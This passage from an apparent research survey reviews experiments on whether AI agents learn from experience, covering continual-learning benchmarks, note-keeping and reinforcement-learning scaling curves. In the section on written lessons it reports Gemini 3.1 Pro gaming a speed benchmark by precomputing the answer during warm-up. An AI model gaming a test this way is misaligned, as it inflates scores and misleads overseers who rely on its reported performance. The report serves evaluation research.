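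Models that reason at length before each answer did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text plausibly. The other is that these models did not have access to their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. For models without reasoning, deleting the old turns reduced the problem, while telling the model to check its answers did not solve it completely.

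The leading agents now run on models that reason before they act, so this finding probably no longer applies to them in its original form. It is also a doubtful explanation for the rising risk that Zhao found in o3 and GPT-5, since both are reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues controlled the history in an artificial task with one correct course and no way to undo a mistake. In most real work an agent can undo its mistakes, so an experiment on recovery has to allow this.

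### Recovery in tasks that last for hours

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 36 research and engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster. The agents had two to twelve hours per task, and a verifier scored their work at successive checkpoints. Each model attempted every task three times.

Li and colleagues used these records to calculate a score for what they call feedback control. One part measures how much of its best result the agent still had at the end. The other applies only after a change that made the result distinctly worse, and measures how much of the loss the agent recovered and how quickly. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.772 to 0.928 out of 1. These scores overstate how well the models recover, because most changes did not make the result worse and a run without a setback was scored only on what the agent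 had kept. After a setback, the models earned between 32% and 71% of the possible credit for recovery.

The models that went through more rounds of changes recovered better. Three models averaged ten or more scored rounds per run and earned 61% to 71% of the credit. Three others averaged about five rounds and earned 52% to 54%, and the seventh averaged 2.5 rounds and earned 32%. Seven models are too few to establish a cause, but an agent that makes more attempts has more chances to regain what it lost. The scores may therefore partly measure persistence, which costs money, as well as skill at finding faults.

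Recovering from errors is also a separate ability from doing well overall. LongCat-2.0 had the highest score for feedback control but came sixth of the seven models on final results. Across all models, feedback control was weakest on tasks that involved developing AI models, at 0.743, although the agents' changes on those tasks nearly always ran without trouble. A change that runs can still make the result worse, and the agent gets no error message when that happens.

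Every agent in this experiment received scores from the verifier, so it cannot replace Huang and colleagues' test of unaided correction. Researchers would have to repeat that test on current models to learn how often these models spoil good work when they review it without outside feedback.

### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests agents on work closer to an ordinary job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks based on their own work, covering 89 roles in 12 fields, including finance, health care and law. Each task has five levels, each a different assignment in the same role, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent helps a team that uses an old processor design. It first works out which later bug fixes the team's chips need, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security and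 writes a notice for customers.

A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. The separate AI agent that marks submissions agreed with human markers on 97% of individual items, but with checklists this long, a single wrong mark can change the result for a level.

The team tested 17 configurations of 11 models and variants in four harnesses. Each configuration worked through all 120 tasks twice, in the same order and with fixed weights, and could keep notes and skills from one task to the next. In the first run, it had one submission per level. In the second, if its first submission failed, it learned which checklist category it had failed, but not which item or the answer, and could revise its work and submit once more.

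Sixteen of the 17 configurations passed more levels in the second run, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The table gives the results for five of the configurations.

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, second submission after feedback | Cost of the two runs |
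|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | $411 and $721 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | $221 and $506 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | $168 and $211 |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | $45 and $97 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | $32 and $48 |

One successful revision at the first level can lead to several more passes, because levels that an agent never reaches count as failed. The gain of 5.3 points therefore does not measure the share of failures that the agents repaired. The first level gives a cleaner comparison because every agent attempts it in every task. At that level, the median configuration had about 14% fewer failures in the second run than in the first, and Opus 5 had 32% fewer.

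Even these figures are little help in estimating r in the repair formula, because in both runs an agent could test and fix its work as often as it liked before submitting it. The second submission therefore measures how well an agent can fix errors it had missed, once an examiner has pointed to the general area. Opus 5's second run produced 33 more passes and cost $310 more, or about $9 for each additional pass, compared with $1.60 per pass in the first run. Some of the extra money went on later levels that Opus 5 would not otherwise have reached.

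*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that its design does not separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra attempt. An agent told only that it has failed may find the fault by looking again, without a diagnosis. The verdict also protects correct submissions, because an agent that passes moves on and cannot spoil its work. GPT-3.5 had the same protection when the experimenters used the answer key. A further run that gave agents only the verdict and a second submission would show what the diagnosis adds.

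The software around the model, called the harness, also seems to affect how much the model benefits. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 5.5 points in one harness and lost 1.3 in another. The six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28% of levels in the second run with Hermes-Agent and 17% with OpenClaw. Newer models were not always better, as Gemini 3.8 Flash passed fewer levels than Gemini 3.7 Flash in both runs with the same harness. Each configuration has one result under each set of rules, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

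In the second run, the median configuration passed the second level in 55% of the tasks where it had passed the first, and the fifth level in 80% of those where it had passed the fourth. This rise looks like learning on the job, but the agent reaches the later levels in only a few tasks, and those are the ones that suit it best. The same selection effect makes the risk appear to fall in Zhao's mixture of easy and hard tasks. The pass rates combine this effect with any effect of the agent's greater experience of the task by the later levels.

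There is also no control without retained notes. Both runs let agents carry what they had saved from task to task, so comparing them cannot show whether the saved material helped. *Continual Learning Exam* describes an experiment that would show this by resetting the harness to its initial state before each task while keeping the model, tasks, feedback and budget the same.

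## Experiments on carrying experience from one task to the next

Unlike the Continual Learning Exam, several other experiments from 2026 include a control in which the agent starts every task afresh. They all use models with fixed weights, so an agent can carry over only text and files.

The simplest method is to leave the full history in the context window, so that an agent on its tenth task can still read everything it did on the first nine. But a long history takes more computation to process, and eventually the window fills up. An agent can also save notes, as the billing agent did, or working code. Saved code preserves a method exactly but helps only where the method still applies. In some systems, separate software extracts facts from the agent's work, stores them and retrieves those that seem relevant to the current step.

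The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It proposes that an agent finish each task by writing a few short memories, which stay in the context window, and longer documentation, which it can search when necessary. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the current task needs half of them. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each would take 50 days to fill the other half. The essay predicts that by then the developer will have released a better model that can compress the old memories.

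Writing good notes is hard, however. The model has to separate what it learned only in the current session from what it learned in training, which a fresh session will already have. It also has to predict how a later session will interpret the notes. Reading notes causes problems too, and according to the essay, one model, Kimi K2.5, tends to bring up notes unrelated to the task. The essay suggests training models to write better notes by scoring how well later sessions perform with them, but this has not been tested.

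### Comparing an agent with its own fresh start

Suppose the billing agent takes 30 minutes over its first repair and 15 over its twentieth. It may have learned something, or the twentieth bug may have been easier. To find out, the company can give the twentieth bug to a copy of the agent that has no notes from the earlier repairs. If the copy takes 25 minutes, retained experience saved ten minutes and the easier bug saved five. Researchers call a run stateful if the agent keeps what it has accumulated, and stateless if they reset it before each task. Comparing the two isolates learning because both use the same model and tasks.

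Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a test around this comparison. It covers six domains: fixing bugs in two software projects, tracking radio transmitters, estimating survival rates for a fictional disease, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each domain has a series of 12 to 120 problems with a shared hidden structure, such as an opponent's fixed strategy. An agent can't know this structure from its training but can discover it as it works. The measure of learning is

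gain = (r_stateful − r_stateless) / (r_max − r_stateless)

where the first two rewards are averages over the series and r_max is the highest average possible. The gain is the share of the available improvement that the agent achieved. An agent that goes from 80% to 90% therefore has the same gain, 50%, as one that goes from 20% to 60%.

In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews. The tables and columns have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores zero. One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that remembers which table holds the electronics reviews and which column marks a purchase as verified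 needs only one query, while a fresh agent first needs two or three to learn those facts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the Claude Code harness, scored 8.20 out of 40 when it started afresh for every question and 22.05 when it kept its history. Its gain was

(22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20) = 43.6%

which was the highest on this task. If every answer had been correct, it would have used about 12 queries per question without its history and fewer than seven with it. Some of the improvement probably came from giving fewer wrong answers instead.

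After question 20, the database gains a new column with the current prices of electronics, but the old column is still there. An agent that keeps using the old column gets out-of-date prices and no error message. Asawa and colleagues report that agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong, though they do not count how often this happened.

### Full history against written notes

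The table compares ways of keeping experience, using two models. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window and no special memory software had the highest average gain across the six domains, at 25.4%.

| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| History, compressed when it gets long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
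| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Extracted facts, retrieved when relevant (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| A playbook, revised after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform the notes and the playbook, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as plain history at the same cost. The estimates are also rough. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 with full history runs from 11% to 29%, and the intervals leave out any noise in the stateless runs, which the researchers did only once.

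The winning system's gain varies widely between domains. Calculated from the totals in the paper, it is 71% in sales forecasting, 23–25% in the database, radio and software tasks, 7% in the disease task and 3% in poker. Without sales forecasting, the average gain would be 16%. In that task, the agent sees one store's figures for the past year and has to forecast sales at all three stores. The company discards its older figures, so an agent that saved them has more data. A human forecaster who kept the old figures would have the same advantage without having become more skilled.

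Keeping notes sometimes made an agent play worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 big blinds (the usual unit for poker winnings) when it played each hand afresh, but 115 when it kept its notes from hand to hand. The opponent's strategy changes four times during the series, so notes about one strategy may have been wrong for the next. With full history, the same model won slightly more than it did without.

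A large gain can also reflect very poor starting performance. In the disease task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system, but its estimates were still less accurate than those obtained by assigning every group of patients the study's average survival rate.

Stubbornness doesn't explain the failures that Asawa and colleagues describe in detail. In one, an agent decided that it had overestimated New York sales of a certain bed frame, and forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. A year later it decided that it had underestimated them, and forecast 321, rising to 580. Its overall score had barely changed in between, falling from 0.945 to 0.936. Agents can also fail to apply information they have kept. One had seen relevant evidence in earlier disease studies but did not use it, and submitted identical figures for 28 of the 36 groups of patients.

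### Faster starts and similar finishes

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, compared stateful and stateless runs on longer pieces of work. Five agents wrote code to build predictive models, for example of electricity demand or road traffic. The tasks came in nine families of three to five, and tasks in each family shared features such as the underlying data or the kind of equation to find. An agent normally had 30 minutes per task. It could submit any number of solutions but had to choose one as its final answer, and a hidden test scored every submission from 0 to 100. In the stateful run, the agent kept its session and files throughout a family, while in the stateless run it began each task with a new session and an empty workspace.

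The table shows the stateful run's lead at four points in the time allowed, based on the best solution submitted by then, and each run's time to its first valid submission.

| Agent | Lead at 25% | Lead at 50% | Lead at 75% | Lead at deadline | Minutes to first valid solution, stateful and stateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +18.3 | +19.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 | 7.7 and 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +11.4 | +9.5 | +3.5 | −1.2 | 6.1 and 8.5 |
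| Kimi K3 | +44.6 | +26.1 | +13.2 | +1.7 | 9.5 and 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +26.7 | +21.3 | +24.6 | +6.9 | 7.7 and 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +18.9 | +1.6 | −6.2 | −0.5 | 8.4 and 9.2 |
| Average | +24.0 | +15.7 | +6.5 | +1.2 | 7.9 and 12.8 |

An agent scores zero until it submits something valid, so much of the early lead arose because the stateless agent had not yet submitted anything. Qin and colleagues checked this by starting each run's clock at its first valid solution. Sonnet 4.6 kept a lead of 6.6 points, averaged over the remaining time, while the differences for the other four agents were within about 1.5 points of zero. When they also subtracted the quality of the first solution, no agent had an advantage. Experience helped the agents find a working solution sooner, and in Sonnet's case a better one, but it did not help them improve that solution.

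Experience therefore makes a large difference when a forecast is needed in ten minutes, but very little when it can wait half an hour. As with Wright's aeroplanes, practice mainly saved time, with little sign that it gave the agents new abilities. Only Sonnet 4.6 chose clearly better final answers in the stateful run. Its gain averaged 7.6 points, and about 60% of that came from one of the nine families, in which agents had to recover equations from data.

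More time per task seems to reduce the advantage further. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol limits of 15, 30 or 60 minutes per task in one family of tasks. With longer limits, the stateful agent's first solutions improved relative to the stateless agent's, perhaps because it had more earlier work to draw on. But its lead in final quality shrank, as the stateless agent had more time to catch up.

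Most of these comparisons rest on one stateful and one stateless run. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times, but only for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stateful run's lead in final quality varied by less than a point, but its lead averaged over the 30 minutes varied by up to 7.1 points. That is about as large as the average lead for Sol (6.1) and Opus 5 (7.5), and more than twice GPT-5.4's (3.0). The early lead is more convincing, because all five agents did better in the stateful run at both a quarter and half of the time allowed.

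### What agents take from earlier work

A stateful agent keeps code, files and the whole conversation, so its lead doesn't show which of these helped. To test written lessons alone, Qin and colleagues had four of the agents write cards summarising their experiments. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it and when it might fail. Agents in fresh sessions then worked on four energy-forecasting tasks with relevant cards, cards from unrelated tasks or no cards.

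Sonnet 4.6's final answers scored 14.7 points higher with relevant cards than with no cards, and 14.9 points higher with irrelevant cards. For GPT-5.4, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Irrelevant cards therefore helped about as much as relevant ones. Perhaps any set of cards conveys good research habits, or perhaps the runs without cards happened to go badly. Either way, comparing only agents with relevant cards and agents with none would have wrongly attributed the improvement to the cards' content.

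Relevant cards could also lead an agent to settle too early. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 received cards showing which kind of model had worked best on what looked like the same data. It had a valid solution after 9.2 minutes, compared with 21.4 minutes with irrelevant cards, but its error was higher, at 0.588 compared with 0.543. With irrelevant cards, it tried more approaches and found a better one.

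Opus 5 learned a sound lesson but then applied it too strictly. On its first task in one family, it began a large computation and reached the deadline without submitting anything. It then wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes before trying to improve it. On a later task it followed the rule, made two valid submissions and scored 0.978, while the stateless agent made eight and scored 0.998. Other programs were competing for the computer's resources during this family of tasks, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

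In their study of seven models on long research and engineering tasks, Li and colleagues also tested whether experience from the first half of a task helps in the second. Near the midpoint of a run, they gave a fresh copy of the agent the current solution without the notes or any code comments. They then compared the next version each agent produced. On 32 tasks scored from 0 to 1, the experienced agent scored higher for six of the seven models, by 0.036 to 0.145. For the seventh, Kimi-K2.7-Code, it scored 0.013 lower. The comparison stops at the next version because the fresh agent could soon have learned what the experienced agent already knew.

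Li and colleagues then had each model write down lessons from its best run on one task and apply them to other tasks of the same broad type. Over 19 tasks, the change in average score ranged from −0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +0.093 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about checking constraints and undoing bad changes. With them, the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. Raising those 13 runs to an average of about 0.41 would account for the whole gain, so the lessons may have helped DeepSeek avoid complete failures without otherwise improving its work.

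Other lessons did not fit the new task. Opus 4.7 had learned to speed up a program by storing results for reuse, and spent six rounds trying this on a task where the inputs rarely repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned a way to cheat. On a task that measured how fast a program computed a cryptographic code, its program computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy once the timer was running. This raised Gemini's best score by 0.620 without making the computation faster. A stateful run can therefore beat a stateless one because the agent has learned about a weakness in the scoring, and the gain formula would count this as learning.

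All three models that Li and colleagues tested this way did better with written lessons than with access to the earlier run's entire workspace. This seems to contradict *Continual Learning Bench*, where full history usually did better than notes. The results probably differ because the two tests require different kinds of information. An agent querying the same database again needs the exact name of a column, which a summary can easily leave out. An agent that moves to a different engineering problem has little use for such details and may do better with a page of general advice. The billing agent needs both kinds of information, because most of its bugs involve the same code and a few are unlike anything it has seen.

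Lessons also did not transfer well between models. GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0 each did better with its own lessons than with the other's, even though GLM was the stronger model. The pooled copies in Patel's argument may avoid this problem because they all run the same model, but a company that switches models may run into it.

### More practice without more improvement

On an experience curve, every doubling of practice brings a further improvement. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents' performance changes with the amount of practice. The agents do household chores in a simulation, choosing each action from a list. A basic chore, such as putting a cup on a table, takes at least six steps, and an advanced one takes at least 12. Without practice, agents completed about half of the basic chores but only 3–12% of the advanced ones. After two related basic chores,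 they completed 16–52% of the advanced ones, depending on the model, the harness and whether they kept the full history or a written summary. Neither the full history nor the summary was consistently better.

The researchers then varied the number of practice chores from zero to six, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash in two harnesses. One practice chore raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, but further chores brought no consistent improvement. With 100 advanced chores in the test, chance could move a success rate by several points, which could have hidden a small upward trend. A trend as steep as the one in aircraft factories would have been visible, because a 20% learning curve would have cut the failure rate from about 65% after one practice chore to 37% after six.

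The first chore may have helped so much because it taught the agents most of what the simulation allows. In a record of their choices, impossible actions were 13–20% less common after practice. Discovering the layout of a database or the right format for a submission similarly saves a lot of time once, and then there is little more to learn.

Qin and colleagues found mixed results. On tasks that drew on the same artificial data, four of the five agents had a larger average lead on every later task than on the first, so experience did accumulate. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 made a weather forecast after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first solution was better than a fresh agent's by 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points respectively, but its final answer was never better. Each figure comes from a single run. All the series are short compared with months of employment, so after hundreds of tasks an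 agent might improve further or accumulate more outdated notes.

### Learning new games, compared with people

None of these experiments tested people on the same tasks, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, does include a human comparison. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. As Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, an agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves. The score compares how many actions the agent needs to finish a level with how many people needed, so an agent that finishes only after a lot of trial and error gets partial credit.

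In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested.

The two scores differ because of what the model can keep while it plays. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. With notes alone, the model has to decide what to record before it understands the game, and it may leave out a detail that turns out to be important. In *Continual Learning Bench*, GPT-5.4 also gained more from full history (20.1%) than from notes (7.8%).

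TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. Keeping the record of play seems to have mattered more than reasoning at length. The test also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, and the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in cases where both harnesses succeeded.

OpenAI had already published a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol completed all six levels. News reports, including one by TNW, later compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness,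 which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest evidence so far that an agent with fixed weights can learn something new in fewer attempts than a typical person. Patel's rough guess about how slowly models learn in training evidently does not apply to what Astra does within a game. But the comparison counts only actions in the game. ARC Prize observed Astra writing down the rules in a compact logical form, which a player can use to work out the effects of many moves before making one. As with EfficientZero and the Atari games, the result would look different if those imagined moves counted as practice.

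The games also suit an agent that learns through text, because a few written rules can describe how each one works, which is not true of a physical skill such as playing the saxophone. Each game ends after a few levels, so an agent can do well without remembering anything beyond the end of the game, whereas an employee needs to remember what went wrong months earlier.

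## Experiments on reinforcement learning and its compute cost

Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played, so the skill it had at the start of each new game came from its training. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights through practice, and experiments on it measure how much practice a model needs and how much compute that takes.

Suppose a developer's training environment contains the billing company's leap-year bug. The model first makes a group of attempts at it, say eight, each on an identical copy of the code. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. A verifier runs the tests and scores each rollout 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training software then calculates each rollout's advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

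A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. The software then adjusts the weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely in the same situation and those in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. The model makes new attempts with its new weights, and the cycle repeats.

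If two of the eight rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each fail has an advantage of −0.58. If only one rollout passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. An agent that passed may have found the date function quickly and then wasted time reopening a file, and training reinforces both steps. Over many rollouts, the wasted step should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so its effects roughly cancel out. Only this averaging separates the steps that mattered from those that didn't, which is one reason the method needs so many attempts.

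If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even though the attempts use as much compute as any others. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better results when they left such groups out of the calculation. They also permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. A model that already fixes a bug every time therefore learns nothing from fixing it again, however long it runs, much as Arrow would have expected.

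### Cheap attempts and exact scores

Reinforcement learning had its most famous early successes in games, where each attempt takes little compute and the rules determine the score. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, whereas its predecessor AlphaGo first learned from human games. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaZero as the example of a system that became stronger without human games. Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable as the system improves, because an equally strong opponent wins about half the games.

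Such practice produced narrow skills. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord recalls that a DeepMind program was superhuman at Go but couldn't have played noughts and crosses against a child. When DeepMind trained programs on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another.

A language model can't start from nothing as AlphaZero did, because a model with random weights would almost never produce a correct solution, and every group would score zero. Developers therefore begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed pre-training with reinforcement learning for R1 in 2025, using maths and programming problems whose answers software could check. R1's large gains in reasoning made the method widely known.

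According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for the R1-Zero model took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains models), or 3.75% of the computing used for its pre-training. One chip running continuously would need more than 11 years to do this, while a thousand would need about four days.

### How much a score can teach

A pass-or-fail score carries little information. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in a score, measured in bits, is

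H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is highest, at one bit, when the model passes half the time. If it passes 1% of the time, a score carries only 0.08 bits on average, because a failure is expected. The length of the rollout does not appear in the formula, so a score for a month of work carries no more information than a score for five minutes of it. The last column of the table gives the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both passes and fails. If all eight get the same result, the weights do not change.

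| Chance that an attempt passes | Information per rollout | Groups of eight that teach something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 99% |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 90% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.8% |

Ord compares this with pre-training, where the model sees the correct answer after every token it predicts. He estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits of information early in pre-training and about 3 bits for most of it. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a maths competition, so a model training on such problems gets less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that agents produce about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half, which would mean less than one bit per million tokens. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per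 hour of training than pre-training does. The gap grows with the length of the task. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says that models practising on month-long projects would progress slowly because they would learn one bit per month.

These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and Ord warns that they may matter less than they seem to. A verdict on the task is nearly always useful, whereas much of the information in pre-training is about details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. R1-Zero shows that we can't tell from the number of bits alone how much a model will improve. If its reinforcement learning produced as many tokens per GPU-hour as its pre-training, then on Ord's figures it received at most about a millionth as much information from reinforcement learning as from pre-training. Its abilities still changed considerably as a result of the reinforcement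 learning.

The limit also applies only to what the model learns from the score. When the billing agent's first edit failed, the error message showed the problem with leap years. A programmer would remember the problem even if the repair never worked. With the basic training method, the model uses the message only to choose its next step in the same rollout, and the weights are then adjusted according to the final score.

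### Estimates of the gap with people

Patel used a count of words to reach his rough figure that a model learns a millionth as much from each example as a person does. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion would be 50,000 times what a person gets, and 200 trillion would be a million times, so his figure is near the top of his range.

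The size of the gap also depends on what counts as data. If a person's data includes everything they see and touch, Patel estimates that it comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would reduce the gap to between a hundredfold and several thousandfold. He doubts that sensory data explains much of the gap, because deaf people take in far less language than others and blind people far less sensory information, without any loss of general intelligence. Patel also argues against the suggestion that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, because the human genome, at 3 gigabytes, is far too small to store what a model's weights store.

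Most of these tokens come from pre-training, so the estimate doesn't directly measure learning from practice. It also compares a person who learns one or two occupations with a model that learns something about nearly all of them. Patel's stronger evidence is that models still need a lot of practice for each new skill after pre-training. A student may try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Developers also hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking criteria.

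Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe a modest training run in which they trained the model Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, which comes to about 1.6 million attempts, or 34 per problem. A person who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need about 137 years of full-time work. The model improved at maths by making a very large number of attempts and learning little from each one.

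Patel calculates that building larger models will not close the gap. Using a formula for how models of different sizes learn during pre-training, he finds that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same level.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Larger models learned more from the same maths problems, but the advantage of size levelled off above about 32 billion parameters.

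### Khatri's scaling curve and its ceiling

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study of how performance changes with the amount of computing spent on reinforcement learning. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and maths problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 problems that the model never practised on, and every 100 steps they had it make 16 attempts at each of these. Its pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

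R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers report a B of about 2 for their best method. With B at 2, a model that has made half its possible gain will reach 80% of that gain after its compute doubles once, 94% after two doublings and 98% after three.

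The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run and using it to predict the next 50,000. The model's results closely matched the prediction. Developers can therefore use the curve to compare methods in short runs before paying for a long one. The method that is ahead at the start isn't always the best choice, because some methods improved quickly and then stopped improving at a lower level of performance.

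The main difference between Khatri's formula and Wright's experience curve is the ceiling, A. On Wright's curve, each doubling of practice cuts the remaining cost by a fifth, whereas under Khatri's formula practice moves the model quickly towards A and then stops helping. The best method had a ceiling of 0.61 on the maths problems, so 39% of attempts would still fail after unlimited training.

Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling. With their starting method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A different formula for updating the weights, larger batches of problems and a higher limit on answer length also helped. Model size mattered a great deal. The larger Llama-4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth as much reinforcement learning.

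However, the effects depend on one another. When the researchers removed one improvement at a time from their final method, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it.

The ceiling therefore depends on the model, the problems and the method. In these experiments, more practice only brought the model closer to the ceiling, and human researchers raised it by changing the combination.

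### Whether the curve really levels off

Studies since then have confirmed that returns to reinforcement learning are fairly predictable, but they have cast doubt on how well anyone can measure the ceiling. Shen and colleagues pre-trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model scored 1 only if it found every move of the solution. They point out that the S-shaped curve flattens only after very long training, so most runs end too early to show where the ceiling is. On the part of the curve they could observe, a straight line on a logarithmic scale was enough:

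R(C) = R_ref + B log₁₀(C/C_ref)

Here R_ref is the score at a reference amount of computing, C_ref, and each tenfold increase in computing adds B to the score. The formula must eventually fail because it has no ceiling, and no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the two formulas. Over the first 200 steps, both fitted so well that it was often impossible to tell them apart. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing used. The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line. A second run, which also included 5,000 programming problems, levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. They had only one run of each kind, so the difference could come from the programming problems or from chance. Predictions were reliable for maths but less so for programming and planning.

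Tan and colleagues fitted a third formula, in which the failure rate falls by a constant percentage each time compute doubles. This is Wright's law with failures in place of cost, and it closely fit the results for models from two families. A power law can fit well while a model is improving quickly, so this result doesn't rule out a ceiling at higher levels of compute.

Companies report similar steady gains for their own models. Meta reports that the pass rate of its Muse Spark model rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps on problems from its training data. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed its training method to produce such gains over many thousands of steps. Neither claim comes from an independent test.

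Under all three formulas, as on Wright's curve, practice at a constant rate eventually brings slower and slower improvement. Under the straight-line formula, a second year of training at the same rate doubles total computing, which brings only 30% of the gain from a tenfold increase. Steady gains under this formula again require total computing to grow exponentially.

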